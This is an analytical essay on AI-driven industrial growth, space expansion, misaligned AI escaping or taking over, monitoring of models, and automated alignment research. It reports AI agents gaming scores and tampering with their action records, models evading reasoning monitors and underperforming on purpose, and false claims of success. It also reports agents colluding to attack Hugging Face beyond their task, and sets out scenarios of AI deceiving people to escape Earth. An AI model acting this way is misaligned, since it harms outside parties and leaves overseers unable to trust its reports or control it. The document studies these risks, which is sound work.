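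Some critics think these estimates are too low. David Manheim, in a reply to Davidson and Hadshar, objects that they assume worker quality follows a normal distribution, with few people far from the average. If the best workers are many times better than the rest, AI that taught everyone to work like them could raise output much more, though only for skills that people can learn from instructions. Another reader asked why Davidson and Hadshar treated biology as a limit on speed, since nobody thinks robots can never run faster than a cheetah. Bacteria do show that rapid copying is possible, but they multiply quickly when surrounded by food, and copying is harder for a machine that has to find and refine its own materials. The estimate for nanotechnology is the least secure of the three, because nobody has built such machines.

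*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) supports the estimate for robot factories with different evidence. Binder uses the US government's 2017 tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium. He calculates how fast all the industries could expand together if they used their output to build more of themselves, including the robots and chips to replace their workers. Output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time. Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four fifths of what they produce, and because extra factories would have no one to work in them. An automated economy that reinvested only half of its output would still double every 20 months.

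This calculation requires no new inventions. Davidson and MacAskill argue in *When will AI transform the physical world?* that the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger in physical industry than in software. One reason to agree is that a second identical factory produces as much as the first, whereas a second copy of an idea adds nothing.

Binder expects the first few years to be slower. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again, because power stations need so much equipment. Investors would compete for machine tools and construction workers, so physical goods would become more expensive at first, and factories might employ more people. But the incentive to build robots would be strong. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

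Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, but that the number was doubling every six months. At that rate, ten more doublings would bring production to 16 million a year in five years. But a trend that starts from so few robots is unreliable, and production of ordinary robotic arms doubles only every eight years. Epoch AI estimates that a surge in demand like those during the Second World War and the war in Ukraine could cut the doubling time for established types of robot to between 10 and 16 months. At 16 months, ten doublings would take 13 years. These figures assume that people still run the factories, so they are a better guide to the start of an industrial explosion than to its later speed.

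Binder's calculation depends on AI being able to do all the work in industry. He argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots, because machines have been precise and strong enough for decades and have mainly lacked good control. If people still had to do one task in 20, he thinks production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour, since people could move from the other 19 tasks to the remaining one. But training them would take much longer if that task required a rare skill, such as repairing the machines that make advanced chips.

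Raw materials seem to be a weaker limit. Mining accounts for only about 1 per cent of output, so even much higher costs would slow growth only slightly. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown several times larger, and replacing fossil fuels with solar and nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

Governments could automate most of industry but keep people in charge of a few essential steps, such as making chips, so that even an AI with a million robots would need people. This would slow growth somewhat, and Binder doubts that every country would accept that, because countries that refused would soon be far richer. If output doubled every year, a country that started two years earlier would produce four times as much as its rival. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to build advanced AI but still expand its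 industry fastest. It might be able to make its citizens consume less and so reinvest more of its output.

### How far the doublings could go

The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, around a ten-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The Sun's total output is about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, or 19 trillion times as much as people use. The following table calculates what would happen if energy use kept doubling at a steady rate, and is not a forecast.

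| Energy use | Doublings from today | One every two years | One a year | One a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the sunlight that reaches Earth | 12 | 24 years | 12 years | 1 year |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 13 | 26 years | 13 years | 13 months |
| A thousandth of the Sun's output | 34 | 68 years | 34 years | Under 3 years |
| The Sun's whole output | 44 | 88 years | 44 years | Under 4 years |

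Because growth is exponential, most of the visible change would come late. Ten doublings before industry used all of the Sun's light, it would be using only about a thousandth. If it doubled every month, people would have about ten months between that point and losing nearly all sunlight.

Heat would limit a growing industrial economy on Earth long before a lack of fuel did. If fusion plants produced half as much power as the sunlight that reaches Earth, which would take only 12 doublings of today's power production, the planet would warm by tens of degrees, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Solar panels would add less heat because they use light that mostly reaches the ground anyway, but they would cover land and sea that people and other living things need. The economy's owners would therefore have good reason to move it into space, even if they wanted to protect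 Earth.

Launching machines into space has become much cheaper. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* reports that the cost of launching a kilogram fell from about $50,000 with the Space Shuttle to under $1,500 with SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, and that SpaceX hoped to reach about $10. At that price, launching 1,000 tonnes of equipment would cost $10 million instead of $1.5 billion, not counting the cost of building it or sending it beyond Earth orbit. Once a factory in space could make most of its own parts, its growth would depend much less on launches.

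Travelling to other galaxies at close to the speed of light takes far more energy. An object's kinetic energy at speed v is

(γ − 1) × m × c², where γ = 1 / √(1 − v²/c²).

Here m is the object's mass and c is the speed of light. At 99 per cent of light speed, γ is about 7.09, so a 1 kg probe needs about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules, the energy the world uses in nearly eight hours. Ten billion such probes would need at least 5.5 × 10²⁷ joules, which is about nine million years of present world energy use but only 14 seconds of the Sun's output. At a tenth of light speed, a single probe would need only the energy the world uses in about 23 seconds, but it would take about ten times as long to arrive.

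### From Mercury to other galaxies

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) work out how a civilisation could spread from one planet to billions of galaxies. They wanted to know why we see no sign of aliens, which is more puzzling if civilisations can spread easily. They assume that humans will eventually be able to do anything that occurs in nature and automate any task humans can perform. They do not predict when this will happen, but they consider AI and self-copying machines plausible within the next few thousand years.

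Armstrong and Sandberg's plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet and launch the material into space, where it becomes more solar collectors that beam energy back for further mining. The aim is a Dyson swarm, a huge number of collectors orbiting the Sun. They assume that a third of the captured sunlight becomes usable energy, that a tenth of this energy goes into lifting material, and that half the planet's material is suitable for making collectors. If the material takes five years to process and put into orbit, the machines would dismantle Mercury in just over 31 years, removing most of its mass in the last four.

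These assumptions imply extremely fast growth, with the area of collectors doubling every seven months on average. Going from one square kilometre to a complete swarm takes about 55 doublings. In a year, one square kilometre of collectors would supply enough energy to launch the material for roughly 130 more. Only energy and the five-year delay limit growth in the model, so it assumes there would be enough mining machines and factories. If the collectors doubled only once a year, as Davidson and Hadshar expect of robot factories, taking the planet apart and building the swarm would still take only about 55 years.

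The swarm would then power launchers that fire probes at other galaxies. Each probe would carry a replicator, a machine that can copy itself and build other things from local materials. Armstrong and Sandberg assume the replicator weighs 30 grams, including its AI. They point out that a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak tree, which makes more acorns. An earlier replicator design, based on much less advanced technology, would have weighed 500 tonnes and taken 500 years to copy itself.

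Most of the probes in their plan carry a rocket to slow down on arrival, and the type of rocket determines how fast they can travel. At least two probes go to each galaxy. The number rises to 40 if they travel at 99 per cent of light speed, because dust would destroy many of them. The times below allow for energy losses in the collectors and launchers.

| Rocket for slowing down | Probe mass | Speed compared with light | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the energy |
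|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours |
| None | 1 kg | 99% | 4.13 billion | 24 minutes |

The paper's title refers to the longest of these times. Probes without rockets would rely on the expansion of the universe to slow them down, which would work only for the most distant galaxies. If the replicators weighed 500 tonnes, collecting the energy would take about 750 to 11,400 years.

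Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest part of the plan. They calculate the number of probes needed for one to survive as

R = exp(d × A × ρ)

where d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section, and ρ is the density of dust particles large enough to destroy it. For the most distant galaxies at 99 per cent of light speed, R is about 31, which they round up to 40. If there were ten times as much dangerous dust, R would be 31 multiplied by itself ten times, or several hundred trillion probes for each galaxy. Even reaching galaxies outside our local group would then become difficult. Shielding might solve the problem, but the plan does not rely on it.

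To escape human control within the solar system, an AI would need only enough working machinery in space to keep itself running and build more machinery, not a launcher that can reach other galaxies. Physics gives us little reason to think that distance alone would stop it.

### Whether a misaligned AI would leave or stay

An AI that did not share human goals might still prefer to avoid a war with people. If it could get a small factory off Earth, it could leave people alone and still gain far more resources than Earth has, because asteroids and Mercury contain plenty of metal and sunlight in space is constant. People would also find it hard to attack machines millions of kilometres away.

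But leaving might cause a conflict. Unless people agreed to launch the equipment, the AI would first have to deceive them or take over a launch site. People might also build another superintelligence after it left, and that one could become a rival. To prevent this, the AI could take control of what people do before it left, or leave some of its own systems behind.

An AI that left Earth would also have reason to stay near the Sun, since the next star is 4.25 light-years away. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and that an advanced computer might use this mass for energy. If the AI's industry kept growing, it would eventually compete with Earth for sunlight, even if the AI had never wanted anything on the planet's surface.

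Yudkowsky argued in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) that the solar system's abundant resources would not keep people safe. Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence building a complete Dyson swarm could leave a gap for Earth and lose very little energy. But Yudkowsky argued that an AI that did not care about people would have no reason to give up even that much. He compared this to the billionaire Bernard Arnault, who would lose the same share of his $170 billion fortune by giving a stranger $77, though the stranger should not expect the money.

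Trade might not protect people either. Under the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. If AI were a thousand times better than people at designing chips but only ten times better at farming, it might likewise gain by leaving the farming to people. But this assumes that people keep their land and sunlight, and Yudkowsky argues that an AI could gain more by taking those resources and using them itself. Similarly, people stopped keeping most working horses once engines became cheaper, even though the horses could still pull carts.

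Yudkowsky's argument also requires an AI that always wants more. He thinks developers will tend to build one, because AI that gives up easily is less useful and earns less money. He cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model, in which the program it was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found another weakness in the test system, started a new copy of the program and made it reveal the answer. This shows that the model was persistent, but not that it wanted unlimited resources. Yudkowsky also argues that an AI would have a reason to capture the Sun's entire output if any part of its goals could always benefit from a little more energy. He adds that a less ambitious AI might build a more ambitious successor to do its work, and that if an AI escaped to live quietly on the power from a solar panel, its developer would consider it a failure and build another.

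Yudkowsky is right that the size of the solar system gives people no protection from an AI that is completely indifferent to them and wants all the energy it can get. But an AI that cared about people even slightly might spare them, because keeping them alive would take so little energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, or roughly two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. Growing their food would take much more, but still a tiny fraction of that output. The main question is therefore whether training would leave an AI with any concern for people, which Yudkowsky treats as a separate argument.

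### Influence without a takeover

AI might change the future well before it could control factories or leave Earth. In *Partial value takeover without world takeover* (worldspiritsockpuppet blog, 2024), Katja Grace of AI Impacts argued that an AI with unusual goals doesn't have to hide them until it is strong enough to seize everything. It could try to persuade people openly, write about its ideas, or subtly treat them as normal in conversations with millions of users. People influence each other in these ways all the time, and their tastes and political opinions change a great deal over a lifetime.

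Grace suggests that controlling 1 per cent of the world might give an AI about 1 per cent of the long-run future in expectation. If the value of influence is proportional to the AI's share, a secure 1 per cent is worth more than an attempt at total control with less than a 1 per cent chance of success. Such an attempt would be even less attractive if people were likely to catch the AI and shut it down. A weak AI might therefore prefer to bargain or persuade.

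This would make its aims easier to notice than those of an AI that pretended to share human goals. It could also do harm much earlier, since people might gradually adopt values they would once have rejected, even if no AI could overpower them. But Grace says that she has not thought the idea through in detail, and that some changes might be harmless or even good for people. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of a single conversation's effect faded within months, so an AI would probably have to talk to the same people many times.

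A takeoff lasting decades would give such an AI plenty of time to influence culture and politics, but in one lasting months, a successor could overtake it before it achieved much. An AI able to run businesses and gather money on its own might also be able to speed up AI research, which would leave it even less time.

### Why first claims in space could last

A small lead on Earth could turn into control of most of the solar system. Suppose two countries expand at the same rate until they have claimed all the available sunlight, and neither attacks the other. If the leader starts n doublings ahead, its final share is

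2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + 1).

A country that started a year before its rival would end up with two thirds of their combined resources if both doubled their holdings every year, and 99.98 per cent if both doubled them every month. The follower could do better by copying the leader's methods and growing faster, or by threatening the leader's machines while there were still few of them.

Readers of *3 stages of competition for the long term future* disagreed about whether space itself adds anything to this advantage. One thought that whoever started a Dyson swarm first could probably dominate everyone else, unless advanced AI had already settled who would dominate. Another wondered whether this dominance was simply a result of fast growth. One commenter also doubted that any single actor could keep control permanently, citing radiation and the difficulty of sending power and data between planets. These problems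 would make a swarm harder to run, but also harder for latecomers to attack or replace.

Claims on other galaxies might be more permanent. As the universe expands, distant galaxies move out of reach, so nobody could follow a probe that left early and travelled fast enough. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a dominant group might send "police probes" everywhere first, to stop others from escaping or claiming the galaxies. The group's values might also change little as it spread. If probes travelled directly to their targets instead of moving from star to star, almost every star would be only two or three generations of machines from the original launch. A few people, or one AI, could therefore write instructions that machines would follow across much of the reachable universe.

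Smaller versions of this contest already exist. The Belfer Center's *New space race* describes the competition between the United States and China to reach the Moon's south pole, which probably contains water ice. Whoever arrives first may gain influence over later access. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026), from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, compares today's space companies with the East India Companies, which gained great power far from the governments that had chartered them. It warns that companies at a frontier can concentrate market power and exploit unclear laws.

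### What the Outer Space Treaty covers

The main law on these questions is the 1967 *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, usually called the Outer Space Treaty. It bars countries from claiming the Moon, planets or any other part of space as national territory, whether by declaring sovereignty or by using or occupying it. Countries may not put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, or build military bases on other worlds. They must authorise and continuously supervise what their companies do in space, and are liable for damage their space objects cause to other countries.

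The treaty leaves much of an industrial explosion unregulated. A country could not own Mercury, but whoever built solar collectors there would keep ownership of them. The treaty has no rule on who owns material that miners remove, or on whether taking a planet apart counts as appropriating it. It also does not limit how much sunlight anyone may capture. Countries can ask to visit each other's installations on other worlds, but this right does not cover collectors orbiting the Sun. If a project might interfere with another country's, the countries have to consult, but neither can veto the other's project.

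The treaty also creates no court or inspection body, and any country can leave on one year's notice. A space industry that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold during that year. An AI that had escaped from its developers would not be a party to the treaty, and no government could provide the supervision the treaty requires.

Governments could agree on clearer rules before anyone can build such an industry. They could decide that capturing a large share of the Sun's light counts as appropriation, and reserve a share of space resources for every country. They could also require joint approval for self-copying machines beyond Earth and for probes leaving the solar system, and extend inspections to machines in open space. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends starting early on legal rules for property beyond Earth. Amendments to the treaty bind only the countries that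 accept them, so amending it would not be enough if the leading countries refused.

The probes in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan would travel for millions or billions of years, so waiting a few decades for an agreement would hardly matter to most of their journeys. But the delay could matter enormously to whoever lost the race to launch them, so each side would want proof that the others were waiting too. Governments could get that proof most easily while everything bound for space still had to leave from launch sites on Earth. Once factories in space could build and launch their own machines, inspectors would have to search the whole solar system.

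## Whether moderately capable systems can be relied on to help

People will have to decide how much safety work to leave to AI long before any AI can build factories in space. The decision depends largely on whether they can check the results. Anyone can rerun a benchmark or have a computer verify a proof, so it matters fairly little who did the work or why. A judgement that a new model is safe is much harder to check, because the only direct test is to give the model a real opportunity to do serious harm.

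In his 2025 essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds according to how people judge it.

| Kind of work | How people judge it | Example from safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Raising a score | They measure the result | Training a model to lie less often on a test |
| Experimental science | They run experiments and compare them with predictions | Finding out which training methods lead a model to hide its aims |
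| Conceptual research | They think and argue | Deciding whether the overall case for a model's safety is sound |

Conceptual research is the hardest kind to judge. Philosophers still disagree about centuries-old questions. Safety researchers disagree about which existing alignment research is any good, so it is unclear whose standard an expert-level AI should meet. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build a trustworthy AI researcher mostly through experiments, but someone still has to combine the results into a judgement about risk, which is conceptual work.

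People can also judge work by the process that produced it. A reader who cannot follow string theory may still trust a textbook because respected physicists wrote it. Researchers usually know that a colleague is trying to get the right answer, but they know much less about an AI's motives. They can learn more by studying its behaviour in many situations or examining its internal workings. They need this evidence most when they cannot check the AI's results, and a scheming AI could try to corrupt the evidence.

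Checking results is a better defence against sabotage than against deliberate underperformance. Researchers can test a training method and find that it does not work. But if a mediocre method works as described, they cannot learn from the test whether the AI held back a better one. Comparing the AI with people helps to some extent, since an AI that beats the best human researchers is at least not holding its work below their level. The comparison stops helping once AI can do far more than people can.

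AI can help with the checking too. Researchers can split a hard question into easier parts, or have two AI systems argue opposite sides while a person judges. Carlsmith doubts this will always be enough. A huge team of people with no training in physics probably could not judge new work in string theory, even by splitting it into very small parts.

### Experiments in which AI does safety research

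Researchers at Anthropic have run two large experiments on safety problems with checkable answers. In the first, from April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked how to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. This is a small-scale version of people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. They measured success as

share of gap recovered = (trained strong model − weak teacher) / (best possible strong model − weak teacher).

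Suppose the weak teacher gets 60 per cent of answers right, and the strong model would get 80 per cent if it learned from correct answers. If the strong model gets 75 per cent after learning from the weak teacher instead, it has recovered three-quarters of the 20-point gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a task of predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings and code, and recovered 0.97. They used 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

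The methods did not always work elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best one recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics but only 0.47 in coding. The second best recovered 0.75 in mathematics and lowered performance in coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-scale commercial model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They tested only one idea at that scale and suspect they applied it poorly. Anthropic also stresses that its researchers had chosen a problem unusually well suited to automation.

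People still did more than choose the problem. They gave each agent a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as examining the model's internal workings. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much as the researchers had. Detailed instructions also hurt progress, because they stopped the agents from trying a small test before a large one.

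The second experiment covered ten faults, including deception, flattery, power seeking and invented facts. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to each fault. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried each one on a small model for about half an hour. They continued until they stopped making progress, for up to 48 hours. A separate program scored the results, and another copy of Claude reviewed the code for rule-breaking before each run.

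Chen and colleagues used three to five tests for each fault. They scored each method by the geometric mean of the shares of the gap it closed on those tests, which penalised uneven progress. A method that closed 80 per cent on two tests and 5 per cent on a third would score about 32 per cent, compared with an ordinary average of 55 per cent. They also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

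The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the fault, according to Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad*. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents worked on only one test, however, the improvement did not carry over, so a good score on that test alone would have been misleading.

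Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who had an average of two and a half years' experience and up to eight hours each to develop an idea. The researchers produced 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. On each fault, the best AI method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and on three of the faults no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison.

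The AI's score was also the best of about 150 attempts, and picking the best score favours lucky results. If 150 equally good methods were each measured with a random error of about two points, the best-looking one would on average appear about five points better than it was. The unseen test is therefore more convincing.

Low cost may be the agents' clearest advantage. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips used for training, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 that one researcher would earn in eight hours. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that about 100 people worked full-time on catastrophic AI risk when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and about six times as many did in 2025. With so few people in the field, cheap agents could help researchers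 test many more ideas.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. This is closer to the plan of using each generation of AI to align the next. Sonnet 5 tried over 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and raised the model's score on an automated audit to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released version. But Sonnet 5 was working to raise that particular score, and the audit covered only the ten faults.

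These experiments are good evidence that AI can already make progress on safety problems that people have defined and learned to measure. They are much weaker evidence about faults that nobody has noticed, because there is no score for an agent to improve. Some faults may also appear only when an AI works on a task for days, which makes experiments on them slow. Chen and colleagues worry that safety will therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. They did not test whether their gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

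### Cheating and monitoring

Even a clear score is useful only if the AI earns it without cheating. In the April experiment, some agents found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, but they detected them and disqualified the entries. In the August experiment, Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents had resubmitted unchanged work in the hope of a luckier score, and none of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. The true rate could be higher, since they could count only the cheating they caught. They also warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an AI that tried harder might be more difficult to catch.

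Cheating can make it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it counted the cheating attempts.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
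| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to about 14 months of progress at the recent rate of one doubling every three months. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other test results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

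METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. OpenAI watched its internal systems closely and avoided training the model to make its written reasoning look better, because such training could have taught it to hide its intentions. But METR said it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might only have learned to avoid detection.

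The same difficulty arose with OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks. But its written reasoning had become harder to monitor. It had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to include incriminating information. Suppose that an older model misbehaves 100 times and monitors catch 80 cases. If they catch 40 cases with the newer model, it may have misbehaved only 50 times, or it may have misbehaved 100 times while the monitors missed more.

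OpenAI has some reason to prefer the hopeful explanation. The monitoring problems came largely from tests in which its researchers had told the model to evade the monitors, and its other tests suggested that Astra was more likely to respect security limits. Hiding something on instruction shows that a model can deceive, but not that it would do so without being told to. Still, the ability matters because developers need monitoring most if a model does have bad aims. In these tests, Astra could also underperform on purpose without the monitors detecting it, which makes it harder to be sure that developers are getting a model's best safety work.

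Monitoring may become harder as companies change how models reason. Astra uses a design called a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same parts of the model repeatedly, so the model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the design until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning. Such a standard would help only as long as a model's writing reflects what it is doing. Chan and colleagues report that the agents in the July break-in at Hugging Face tried to tamper with records of their own actions.

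### Forecasting and mediation

Forecasting also takes judgement, but people can score forecasts once they know the outcome. In 2024, Karger and colleagues launched ForecastBench, which tests AI on questions about future events so that no model can have seen the answers. Expert human forecasters beat the best AI models of the time, which are now several generations old. Chan and colleagues report that AI is now better than human experts, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas will succeed. Chen and colleagues suggest using this ability to choose among safety experiments that are too slow or expensive to run in large numbers.

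A good record on ordinary questions is weaker evidence of skill at forecasting rare disasters. If one forecaster gives a type of event a 1 per cent chance and another gives it 2 per cent, it would take hundreds of similar cases to tell which was right. People can't wait for hundreds of attempted AI takeovers, so they would have to assume that an AI which forecasts elections or experiments well also judges unprecedented events well.

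AI has also helped people with opposing views find common ground. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained an AI mediator on the opinions of people in small groups. The mediator drafted a statement that the whole group might accept, collected criticisms and revised it. Across experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer and less biased. Participants' views often moved closer together, and results were similar in an online assembly chosen to represent the British population.

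Participants could judge for themselves whether a statement reflected their opinions, so people can check part of a mediator's work. It is harder to tell whether the mediator has nudged everyone towards a conclusion it prefers. This concern is more serious because, in later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI persuaded people more effectively than elite debaters did. Governments negotiating over AI would also have secrets and reasons to cheat, unlike the volunteers in these discussions. Still, mediation could be useful early because people can reject a draft agreement they dislike.

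### Judging whether a new model is safe

Researchers have no similar chance to reject a bad answer when making the hardest safety judgements. Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, explain how even honest AI could get these judgements badly wrong. Suppose researchers use one generation of AI to assess whether the next is scheming. They can't measure this directly, so they rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Then they have to decide how much these reveal about the new model.

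Other sciences have survived bad judgements of this kind. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the ether. Experiments and new theory eventually persuaded them to abandon the idea, and nobody died because of the mistake. People may not get the same chance to correct a mistake about a powerful AI.

Combining the evidence is difficult even if every experiment is sound. Imagine ten studies, each with a 30 per cent chance of missing a scheming AI. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten would miss it would be about six in a million. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how AI works, which has a 5 per cent chance of being false. If it is false, every study fails, so the overall chance of missing the scheming AI is about 5 per cent, more than 8,000 times as high. AI agents could easily produce hundreds of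 studies with a shared flaw like this, because copies of one model have the same training and blind spots.

Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's errors to be harder to find. Training rewards AI for work that human reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be those that reviewers miss. AI may also make mistakes that no person would make, or produce more research than anyone can read carefully. Current models already misrepresent their work on difficult tasks. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of cases. People can catch most such errors today but may miss similar ones in a long argument about safety.

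Much therefore depends on whether an AI that does good work people can check will also do good work that nobody can check. Anthropic chose its April problem partly because better ways for weak teachers to train strong students might help people train AI for tasks that are harder to measure. Bowkis and colleagues point out that to confirm the skill carries over, researchers would need the very thing they lack, a way to judge the work nobody can check.

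Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, is more hopeful. According to Transformer, he does not think people are ready to align AI smarter than themselves, but he thinks it would be much easier to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it. It is now realistic for AI to match human researchers on measurable problems, but high scores alone cannot establish that people should trust it that much.

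Researchers can study part of the gap using problems that only some people can judge. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts AI help with questions that experts can already answer, and seeing whether they reach the right conclusions. Researchers could also ask AI to continue real projects whose outcomes became known only after its training data ended. They could also hide errors in a large body of research and see whether reviewers find them. Success would be encouraging for AI near the human level, but there would be no experts to supply the right answers for AI far beyond it.

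## Whether warnings lead to action

If people cannot fully test an AI's aims in advance, they may have to learn about them from its failures. Many who are hopeful about the intermediate stage expect moderately capable systems to misbehave in ways that people can see and survive. Such a failure, known in the field as a warning shot, might persuade companies and governments to act where argument has not, because a real failure is harder to dismiss than a hypothetical one.

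A warning changes the outcome only if the AI misbehaves before it can do irreversible harm and someone notices. The people in charge then have to understand what went wrong, act on it, and keep acting after attention has moved on. If Yudkowsky is right about concealment, there may be no warning at all, since a patient AI would wait until it could win. If each round of self-improvement were much larger than the last, a case Ord describes, the first system to misbehave openly might already be too strong to stop. Even after a clear failure, a company can blame the test instead of the model, or fix the one fault that embarrassed it without addressing the cause.

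### The July break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability, and it intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. An agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks were accidentally impossible.

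Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened next. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered one another and set up an unauthorised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

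Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the hidden data for any task, so they did not need Hugging Face for the answers. But they believed that an automated grader would check their records to see whether they had found the answers in the intended way. They spent days on schemes to fool it, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's grader did not check how they had found the answers, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

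Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Agents also found a way to make their records show a different command from the one they had run, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained small examples of this. The agents were trying to fool the grader, but people rely on the same records to find out what an AI has done. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some agents called the attack unethical and left. Another hesitated because Hugging Face was outside its task, then went ahead when a fellow agent posted a permission it had no authority to give.

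The harm was limited. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, and OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. The outside investigation by Wijk and colleagues had limits. It covered mainly 7 to 13 July, and they had to use unreliable AI agents to read most of the material. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though the investigators say they noted every removal important to their conclusions.

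### The signs OpenAI missed

Agents began leaving notes for one another during training in mid-May, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. OpenAI acknowledges that an internal team saw some of this around the time it happened. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to a test in which agents were using a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity knocked out the system they were using to communicate. OpenAI repaired it, removed the agents' access and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day the agents had a new message board. OpenAI did not detect the renewed activity until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced an intrusion.

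The people who led the response in early July did not know how much the agents had been communicating. They fixed a security hole but did not recognise that what the agents were trying to do was also a problem. This did not require bad faith, since security teams naturally close the holes they find. OpenAI estimates that its monitors of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it had not run them on these tests.

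OpenAI responded better to the public harm than it had to the private signs. It concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, CyberScoop reported, and OpenAI itself called the incident a warning shot. It could have accepted a more comforting explanation, because the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get.

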